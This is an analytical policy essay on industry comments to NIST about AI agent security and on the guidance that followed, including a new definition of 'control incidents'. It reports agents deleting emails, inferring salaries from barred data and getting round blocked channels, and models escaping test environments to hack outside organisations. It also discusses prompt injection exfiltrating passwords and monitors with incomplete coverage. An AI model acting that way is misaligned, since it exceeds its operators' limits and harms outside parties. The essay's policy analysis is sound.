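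As evidence, Anthropic cited the adoption of MCP by companies across the industry within months. The adoption is easy to check, but it shows that the protocol was useful and arrived quickly, not that it was secure. In its answer to question 4(c), Anthropic wrote that security norms for open tools are "underdeveloped" and that developers often grant agents far more access than a task needs. Rapid adoption may have contributed to both problems, because developers connected their tools before anyone had agreed on how to do it safely.

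Anthropic gave up some control over MCP when it gave the protocol to a foundation. To see how much, a reader could check who sits on the foundation's governing board, who can approve changes to the protocol and whether a competitor has ever won a dispute with Anthropic over a change. Anthropic suggested that CAISI take "observer or advisory roles" in such bodies, which would let officials comment but not necessarily vote.

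The second position is about what to standardise. Anthropic told NIST that defences in the model are easier to test in a standard way than controls in a product, because products differ so much. It wanted product standards only if NIST could keep up with the products and explain what those standards would add to model standards.

This preference fits poorly with Anthropic's argument that the harness and the environment, not the model, determine how much damage a failure does. If that is right, standard tests of the model alone would miss much of what customers need to know. The preference also suits Anthropic because its Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models in the Gray Swan contest, and because any product standards would apply to its products.

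The conflict is only partial. Anthropic seems to use "product controls" mainly to mean features such as permission prompts, which do vary with the product and its users. It also asked for tests that resemble real deployments, and for NIST to describe secure default settings for tool developers. But different products can still be given the same test. A tester could put a fake password in a project folder, give the same task to ten coding agents and check whether the password leaves the computer. This would test each product as a whole without requiring developers to build it in a particular way.

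The third is a claim about the market. Under question 1(d), Anthropic wrote that market incentives are "broadly aligned with improved security outcomes", because large companies and regulated industries demand security before they buy. Under 4(c), it wrote that current incentives reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly". Each statement could be true of a different kind of buyer. A bank can demand answers to a long security questionnaire, but a person connecting an agent to their own calendar probably won't ask for any.

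Even a bank can only reward security that it can measure, and Anthropic told NIST that such measures are lacking. In an invented example, a control costs a developer $2 million a year and prevents $5 million in losses, $1 million for the developer and $4 million for customers and outsiders. The control is worth having overall, but the developer would lose $1 million a year by adding it. If customers could see the improvement and paid $1.5 million more for the safer product, the developer would gain $500,000.

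Anthropic's argument for better measurement is therefore also a reason not to assume that incentives are already aligned. Better measurement would not help people who never buy the product, such as a supplier whose payment an agent sends to a criminal. Protecting them would require liability, regulation or a customer who cares about them.

Anthropic also admitted that an agent has "no reliable way" to tell genuine tool output from hidden instructions, and that the company's tests of whether models recognise consequential actions, and whether monitors catch the ones models miss, show "meaningful but incomplete coverage". These admissions make the filing more credible, but they do Anthropic little harm, since competitors have the same problems and researchers had already published evidence of them. The filing does not give an attack success rate for Claude in Chrome, which would have been more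 damaging because a customer could have used it to choose another product.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in October

Seven months after the filing, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic representatives had pitched to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Such a draft can be better evidence than a public comment of what a company would accept, because the company doesn't expect the public to see it.

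The bill deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, while the filing deals with the security of agents. Anthropic can consistently ask for binding rules on the first and oppose technical mandates on the second. In the filing, it had already acknowledged that regulators might adopt some measurement requirements.

The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, between the filing and the bill, is a closer comparison. The October column below draws on *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

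| Subject | March filing | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Praise for voluntary testing by CAISI | Mandatory for large developers | Mandatory |
| Who may evaluate | Not discussed | Published standards, possible licensing | Evaluators certify themselves; no federal power to set standards |
| Paying evaluators | Not discussed | Public or pooled funding to keep them independent | Developers may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
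| Stopping a model | Not discussed | Several options, including action through the courts | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Not discussed | Federal law should override them only if it is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

Anthropic moved towards binding rules between March and June, then retreated on several points by October. The last row shows the retreat most clearly. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime that matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. The October draft seems to fail that condition because it lacks standards for evaluators, which were among those measures.

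The draft also differs from Amodei's comparison with aviation, in which a manufacturer has to show that an aircraft design is safe before the FAA certifies it. Under the draft, the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. According to Stanciuc, the danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Hashim adds that the court would weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer.

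Commercial interest is one explanation for these choices. Hashim offers a second explanation, that Anthropic wants protection from an executive branch that has already targeted it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a third in a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He described the draft as a partial translation of the June framework and noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a bill that doesn't limit regulation. He also wrote that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, and that the damage thresholds came from California law.

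Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Hashim criticized the draft but judged it better than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, on company security and on models that escape their developer's control.

A negotiating draft shows what a company would settle for, which may be less than it wants. The draft still gives NIST reason to be careful with the filing's general assurances, such as the statement that better measurement will encourage a "race to the top". Letting buyers choose their evaluators could start a race to the bottom if nobody sets standards for the evaluators, as critics of the bill have argued. The draft has no bearing on Anthropic's technical claims, since measures like sandboxing limit the damage from a hijacked agent regardless of the company's position on legislation.

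### Cognition's case for virtual machines

Cognition AI's preference for virtual machines over containers is a good test of whether a reader can judge a vendor's argument on its merits. Wallsten and Oh Lam summarise that preference in only one sentence, so a reader would need Cognition's filing, docket number 0510, to see what evidence, if any, the company offered.

If Cognition's coding agent Devin already runs in virtual machines, the company could gain from a NIST recommendation to use them, because competitors that use containers would have to change their systems and Cognition would not. Customers might also pay more, because virtual machines generally use more memory and take longer to start.

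A reader can judge the technical argument without trusting Cognition. Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a malicious script that exploits a flaw there may be able to take over every other container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so to reach the others, the script would also have to break through the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

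One such flaw in the Linux kernel, Dirty Pipe, disclosed in 2022, let ordinary programs overwrite files they were only allowed to read, and researchers used it to break out of containers. Attackers have also found flaws in hypervisors, so virtual machines reduce the risk but don't remove it. Amazon uses small virtual machines to separate customers' code in its Lambda service. It pays for the extra computing itself, so its choice is better evidence than a vendor's recommendation.

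Cognition's argument is sound for agents that run untrusted code, especially when several customers share a machine. It matters less when an agent has a company's passwords and an open internet connection, because a hidden instruction can make the agent send out the passwords from a virtual machine as easily as from a container. A company with a limited budget should usually start by removing passwords the agent doesn't need and restricting its outgoing traffic.

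NIST could accept Cognition's reasoning without adopting its product choice. It could recommend that no single kernel flaw should expose another customer's data. Virtual machines or a separate computer for each customer would meet that standard. Developers could also propose newer designs, such as software that handles a program's requests before they reach the shared kernel, and testers could judge whether those designs provide enough protection.

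### Whether security standards would limit competition

A standard that matches one company's product can hurt that company's competitors even if the engineering is good. Wallsten and Oh Lam discuss this risk as part of regulatory capture, in which companies steer rules to their own advantage. They don't think capture is a major problem for now. The filers work at many different layers, including models, identity, cloud services, monitoring and sandboxing, and no layer is concentrated enough for one company to dictate the whole framework.

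They see more danger in the standards process itself. If NIST chose a design, the company behind it would gain a lasting advantage, and the choice would create the barrier to entry they warn of in agent identity. In their view, the same applies to certification schemes and any required layer of enforcement, even if the standard is voluntary. They say NIST should examine whether standards will harm competition, but don't predict that harm.

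The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Having many layers doesn't guarantee competition within each one, and some companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, work at several. Fragmentation also does little to stop companies from pursuing a shared interest. An identity vendor and a model developer may disagree about whose product should control an agent, but both may prefer voluntary guidance to legal liability. The trade associations' requests in this docket look more like the pursuit of a shared interest than one company's plan.

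Compliance often has a fixed cost, which is a further problem for smaller companies. If certification cost $300,000 a year, it would take 0.3% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales, but 15% for one with $2 million. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that every developer has the resources of the largest companies. A list of ACT's members and sponsors would show whose interests the warning serves.

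The roundup also wrongly calls ACT "the only filer to raise this directly". TechNet warned that "pay to play" identity schemes could shut out startups, open-source projects and small developers, and that costly certification could reduce competition and increase lock-in, where customers can't easily change suppliers. Anthropic called open standards "a competition policy tool" and objected to gatekeepers in both tools and identity.

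TechNet's and Anthropic's filings may not be independent on this point. Both describe intermediaries that block agents by default or charge them fees, and both ask NIST to use data on how people use agents. TechNet may have drawn on Anthropic's views, or both may have drawn on someone else's.

Filers' warnings also follow their interests. Anthropic wants open tools and protocols so that AI companies compete on the quality of their models, but it doesn't discuss how few companies can afford to train the most advanced ones. NIST could look for market concentration at every layer, including those that no filer complained about. Before recommending a design, it could ask two unrelated companies, one of them small, to build working versions without buying anything from the company that proposed it.

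## Tracing comments into published standards

By December 2026 NIST had published guidance on several subjects that filers raised in March, including agents' credentials and harm that occurs without an attacker. This overlap doesn't show that the comments influenced NIST. NIST was already working on some of these subjects when it issued the RFI, and agents caused serious incidents over the summer that would have required a response anyway. A reader usually has to infer which comments, if any, made a difference.

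### A method for judging influence

Starting from the filing is best because someone who starts from the guidance will notice the filings that match it and overlook the many that don't.

1. Write down the request as something NIST could visibly do or fail to do. "Tell companies not to share passwords with agents" works, but "support secure adoption" is too vague to check.
2. Search later guidance for text that does it, using both "AI agent" and "SI agent".
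3. Search NIST's publications from before the RFI for the same idea. If NIST already held it, the filing can't have introduced it.
4. Check whether NIST cites the comments, and which set of comments it means.
5. List other possible causes, such as an incident, a new law or another agency's work.

A shared topic is the weakest evidence that a comment influenced a standard. In their October key practices, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to limit agents' access "consistent with least privilege". Many commenters asked for this, but NIST had already mentioned least privilege in the RFI.

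Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when it is unusual. Anthropic warned in March about "consent fatigue", and in August NIST warned in *Back to the Future*, its first post on agent identity, that too many approval requests create "a severe risk of consent fatigue". However, the post compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one. Security engineers already called that problem "MFA fatigue", so NIST's staff could have come up with the phrase independently. A shared mistake or odd number would be more convincing, because two writers rarely produce the same one by chance.

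The strongest evidence is a statement by the agency that it relied on comments. The August post includes such a statement: its topics "are drawn from public comments" and from talks with people in the industry. But those comments were on the concept paper about agent identity, in which Booth and colleagues wrote that their questions "complement but are distinct from" those in the RFI. A company that answered only the RFI therefore can't use the post to show that NIST took its advice. The post also doesn't identify which of the roughly 600 responses mattered.

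Counting only the requests that succeed exaggerates a filing's influence, so a fair test counts the failures too. Suppose a filing makes five requests, and each has an independent 20% chance of appearing in later guidance whether or not anyone files. The chance that at least one appears is 67%. A trade association could truthfully tell its members that NIST adopted one of its recommendations even if nobody at NIST had opened the filing.

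### Whose comments change federal rules

Political scientists have tested the influence of comments on binding rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules to compare what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between its proposed and final versions. Rules tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what others wanted. This effect was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of commenters.

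An earlier study, Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), examined 11 rules at three agencies and found no consistent advantage for business. Agencies tended to listen most to commenters who supported the agencies' existing plans.

If the same is true at NIST, the filers most likely to get what they requested are those who asked it to continue on its existing course, such as the trade associations that wanted voluntary guidance and extensions to existing frameworks. NIST has mostly done what these associations asked, but it might have done so without their comments.

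These findings apply only partly to an RFI. The researchers could measure change because each rule had a published draft, but NIST asked its questions before it had a draft. NIST also had no duty to answer the comments, so a detailed objection carried less legal weight.

Comments might still matter more at this early stage, when officials have fewer fixed plans. Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) found that informal contact before an agency publishes a proposal can shape what goes into it and keep other items out. Such contact leaves little trace in a docket. CAISI has agreements to test some developers' models, and NIST's staff regularly meet companies. A company could persuade NIST in a meeting and repeat the point in its filing, and anyone comparing the filing with the published standard would then credit the filing.

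### What NIST published after the request

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, while the RFI was still open. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. When Anthropic asked NIST in March to recognise industry-led groups that develop such protocols, it partly endorsed a plan NIST had already announced.

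The table lists the initiative and the guidance that followed.

| Date | Publication | Request it bears on | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Support for industry-led protocols (Anthropic) | Largely met, but announced before Anthropic filed |
| 27 August 2026 | First post on agent identity | Separate credentials for agents (OpenID Foundation, Okta) | Met as advice, not as a standard |
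| 15 September 2026 | Guidelines on protecting tokens | Safer handling of tokens (OpenID Foundation) | Final guidelines on tokens in general |
| 16 October 2026 | Joint key practices on incidents | Terms for harm without an attacker (Anthropic); mandatory reporting (Mallah) | Terms partly met; reporting remains voluntary |
| 27 October 2026 | Second post on agent identity | Guidance on agent identity (several filers) | Design advice, not a standard |
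| 9 November 2026 | Draft taxonomy of attacks | A fuller catalogue of attacks (Siskind and colleagues) | Open for comment until 18 December |
| 2027 (planned) | SP 800-53 overlay for agents | Extending existing frameworks (BSA, TechNet and others) | Not met yet |

**Agent identity.** NIST's August post comes close to what the OpenID Foundation subgroup asked for. NIST called credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and wrote that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system operating them. It criticised fixed API keys because anyone who obtains one can use it but, unlike the subgroup, didn't call for an end to them.

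*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is the follow-up in the series. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, gave a talk in November on how responses to the concept paper had "shaped" the planned demonstration project. This is the most direct claim of influence in the sequence, but it again concerns responses to the concept paper.

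Other work gave similar advice. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September, but it had published a draft in December 2025, before the RFI. According to Enterprise Security Tech, CISA and partner agencies also recommended treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges. Because so many people gave the same advice, it is hard to credit any one filer with it.

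According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, filers most often asked for existing frameworks to be extended, and NIST is doing so slowly. Its control overlay project published a concept paper in August 2025, when NIST hoped to release the first draft early in fiscal year 2026. By January 2026, NIST (2026) was aiming to release that draft by the end of June and had put the agent overlay last of five planned volumes. It expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October, still proposes overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but lists no draft of either.

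The order NIST set for its overlays in January can help test whether the comments influenced its priorities, because NIST published that order on the day it issued the RFI, before it could have read any comments. If NIST now moved the agent overlay ahead of the others, the comments would be a plausible reason. If the agent overlay stays last, hundreds of comments about agents have not visibly changed NIST's priorities.

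To write an overlay, NIST's staff take a list of known attacks, match each to controls in SP 800-53 and adapt those controls to the technology. Because this method starts from attacks, it could also easily miss failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong emails. The outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies but doesn't act as an agent, includes least privilege and system monitoring but not the controls on identifying services or restoring systems. NIST described the outline's list of controls as incomplete, so the agent overlay could add both.

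**The attack taxonomy.** The draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) builds on NIST's AI 100-2 series and adds an index of attacks on agents. In its announcement, NIST (2026) credited a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, but didn't mention the RFI comments.

The one link between the draft and the docket is Maia Hamin, who co-wrote both the draft and AI 800-5, NIST's summary of the comments. She therefore knew what filers had asked for, but this doesn't show that she drew on those requests. Her co-authors on the draft include researchers from Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute, who had their own knowledge of attacks.

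The taxonomy will be easier to study than the RFI because people are commenting on a draft. Once NIST publishes the final version, a reader can compare it with the draft and check which changes match a comment, much as Yackee and Yackee did with rules. Saving a copy of the draft now would help.

**Requests still unmet.** None of these publications creates the binding minimum standards that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wanted, or the agreed measure of resistance to prompt injection that Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum wanted. NIST also has no solution for agents that consumers use on other companies' websites. In August it said work on tying an agent's credentials to a consumer's identity was still in its "early phases".

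### Anthropic's examples under the new definition

Anthropic asked for terms that cover harm without an attacker, and the October key practices define a new one. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions". These actions must compromise policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

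The agencies compare this definition with the older one in SP 800-61 and federal law. They explain that in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But a control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment, a message to an outsider or the movement of a machine.

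The table applies the definition to the three examples in Anthropic's filing.

| Example | Did the operator direct the action? | Did it compromise a policy or control? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | Yes, on the natural reading of the request | Only if the company had a relevant rule, such as asking before bulk deletion | Probably not |
| Calendar message | Only in part, since the user wanted the message passed on but didn't choose the route | Yes if the company had disconnected email to stop the agent contacting people | Depends on why the agent had no email |
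| Inferred salaries | No, unless someone asked for the salaries | Yes if the company had barred the agent from the HR system to protect salary data | Probably yes |

The salary case fits best because the definition covers implicit policies. The company didn't need a written rule against working out salaries from other documents, because any reasonable person would understand that the bar on the HR system ruled that out too. The agencies also mention an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", which describes offer letters in shared storage fairly well.

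If an employee had asked the agent what a colleague earned, whether the agent's action was a control incident would depend on who counts as the operator. The employee gave the instruction, but the company set the limits. If the employee counted as the operator, the action would have been instructed, and the company would have no control incident to record.

The word "significant" matters most for the calendar message. Sending a customer list to a competitor this way would probably count as significant, but a harmless note about a changed meeting probably wouldn't, even if the company had banned the agent from contacting people.

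The email deletion caused the clearest damage but was the worst fit, because the user had arguably told the agent to delete all 970 emails. A company could make such a case fit better by following the key practices' advice to give agents clear limits. For example, if it told the agent to ask before deleting more than 50 emails, deleting 970 without asking would break an explicit policy.

The new definition doesn't cover prompt injection. The agencies consider an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to be acting under instruction, because an attacker directed it. The deletion would not count as a control incident if hidden text in a message had caused it, even though the user would lose the same emails.

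This also affects the Foundation for American Innovation's request for standard reports of near misses, including blocked prompt injections. The agencies define a near miss as an event that could have become a control incident, so a blocked injection wouldn't normally qualify. They also left severity scores for future work. A company could follow this guidance on near misses without producing the data the foundation wanted.

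Anthropic got much of what it asked for. The agencies recognised the agent itself as a source of harm, and the definition doesn't require that anyone acted "without lawful authority". Broad terms such as "significant" and "implicit" also avoid the bright-line test that Anthropic opposed. But the key practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies wrote only that the practices "may also apply to deployers", which is weak support for an ordinary company whose AI assistant has inferred employees' salaries.

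### Whether the summer's incidents explain the guidance

The agencies had a more urgent reason to write about agents than a comment from March. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had left test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many researchers at the leading developers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

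These incidents explain the scope of the key practices better than the filings do. Most filers wrote about agents that companies and consumers already use, while the agencies wrote mainly about training and testing. The agencies recommend restricting an agent's network access to a list of approved destinations, looking for ways it could copy its model's weights, and being able to shut it down quickly. According to Johnson, security experts had said that the test environments involved in the escapes lacked technical controls and outside monitoring.

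The incidents explain the definition less well. The agencies didn't need a new term for the break-ins, which the older definition already covered, and the escapes didn't require a definition that extends to payments and machinery. That breadth is closer to Anthropic's argument that harm often lies in what an agent does in the world.

NIST may also have reached the same idea independently. It had already listed uncompromised models that cause harm as one of three kinds of risk in the RFI, two months before Anthropic filed its comment. The table compares the explanations.

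| Feature of the October key practices | Anthropic's filing | Summer incidents | NIST's own RFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with no attacker | Explains it | Explain it | Explains it |
| Focus on training and testing | Doesn't explain it | Explain it | Doesn't explain it |
| Contrast with the older definition | Explains it | Explain it in part | Doesn't explain it |
| Payments, messages and machinery | Explains it in part | Don't explain them | Explains it in part |

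The contrast with the older definition is the best evidence for Anthropic's influence, because the agencies cite both texts that Anthropic had criticised, SP 800-61 and the definition in federal law. But they might have drawn this contrast anyway, since anyone defining a new kind of incident would have to explain how it differs from the existing kind, and CISA and NSA work with the existing definition every day. Microsoft also reportedly made a similar argument to Anthropic's, so even a clear sign of influence wouldn't show which filer was responsible.

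Judging only by shared topics, the Future of Life Institute has about as good a case as Anthropic for having influenced the guidance. Mallah had called advanced agents potential insider threats and wanted monitoring systems that could shut an agent down. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "frequently", and to build ways to stop agents rapidly.

In their introduction, NIST, NSA and CISA credit existing cybersecurity guidance, including SP 800-61, but not the RFI. Most likely, the summer's incidents determined when the agencies published and whom they addressed, and ideas already in circulation, including those in the filings, helped shape the definition. Earlier drafts or emails between the agencies, which a reader could request under the Freedom of Information Act, could provide better evidence. If a draft from before the summer contained the same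 definition, the incidents could not have prompted it.

Anthropic's filing called the threats "largely theoretical today", but within months the company was among those disclosing real incidents. Although the filing was wrong about how soon the threats would matter, the research behind its list had identified the right kind of danger. Anthropic's "central case" was an agent that does harm without being compromised.

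Anthropic may also have observed few incidents because nobody was looking closely. If researchers at the developers could later believe that hundreds of escapes had gone unnoticed, the lack of known cases in March was poor evidence that none had happened. NIST should give more weight to a filer's statement that something hasn't happened when the filer also explains how it would have found out.

### What the practices offer victims

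Some of the harm in the summer's incidents fell on organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves such organisations "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, an incident-response company that benefits when others worry about being unprepared, but the criticism is easy to check against the practices.

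The guidance makes some provision for victims. The agencies advise developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists the last stage of the guidance as coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

But the voluntary practices depend almost entirely on the developer. Suppose an agent under test breaks into a small manufacturer's server and copies its designs. The manufacturer may see only a connection from a rented cloud computer, with no sign that an AI agent was responsible or of which company was running it, so it wouldn't know which developer's reporting channel to use. It would hear from the developer only if the developer noticed the break-in and followed the guidance. Otherwise, the practices give the manufacturer no right to be told, to see the logs or to recover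 its costs.

The criticism is therefore right about obligations, but NIST could not have created them by itself. Congress or the states would have to require notice, or courts would have to award damages. NIST could still publish separate advice for organisations that an agent may have attacked, including which records to keep and whom to contact.

### How voluntary guidance comes to bind

Other institutions can turn NIST's advice into an obligation. For example, NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies, and in May 2017 President Trump signed an executive order that required federal agencies to use it. The next year Ohio passed a law that doesn't require businesses to follow the framework but gives them a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to it or to one of several alternatives.

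Procurement can be stricter. The Defense Department requires many contractors to follow another NIST publication, SP 800-171, to protect sensitive information. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet such requirements in its contracts. An agency that buys AI agents could also require the October practices in its contracts.

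Cyber insurers often ask on application forms whether a company uses particular controls, and they may refuse cover or charge more if it doesn't. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could ask an AI developer whether it restricts its agents' network access to approved destinations. A developer that wrongly answered "yes" might lose its cover after one of its agents escaped.

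**Negligence suits** are another route. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST's standards to become a benchmark for reasonable care. If the manufacturer sued, it could point out that three federal agencies had recommended restricting network access, but the developer gave its agent unrestricted internet access. The developer could reply that the guidance is voluntary, that it describes "emerging approaches", and that it recommends a strict list of approved destinations only "where possible". A court could treat the guidance as evidence of reasonable care without treating a departure from it as proof of negligence.

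Small changes of wording can therefore cost or save companies money years after publication. "Where possible" lets a developer argue that a control was impractical, and a definition limited to "significant" actions lets it argue that an event was too minor to report. This gives companies a reason to comment on the draft taxonomy before 18 December, even though nobody has to follow it.
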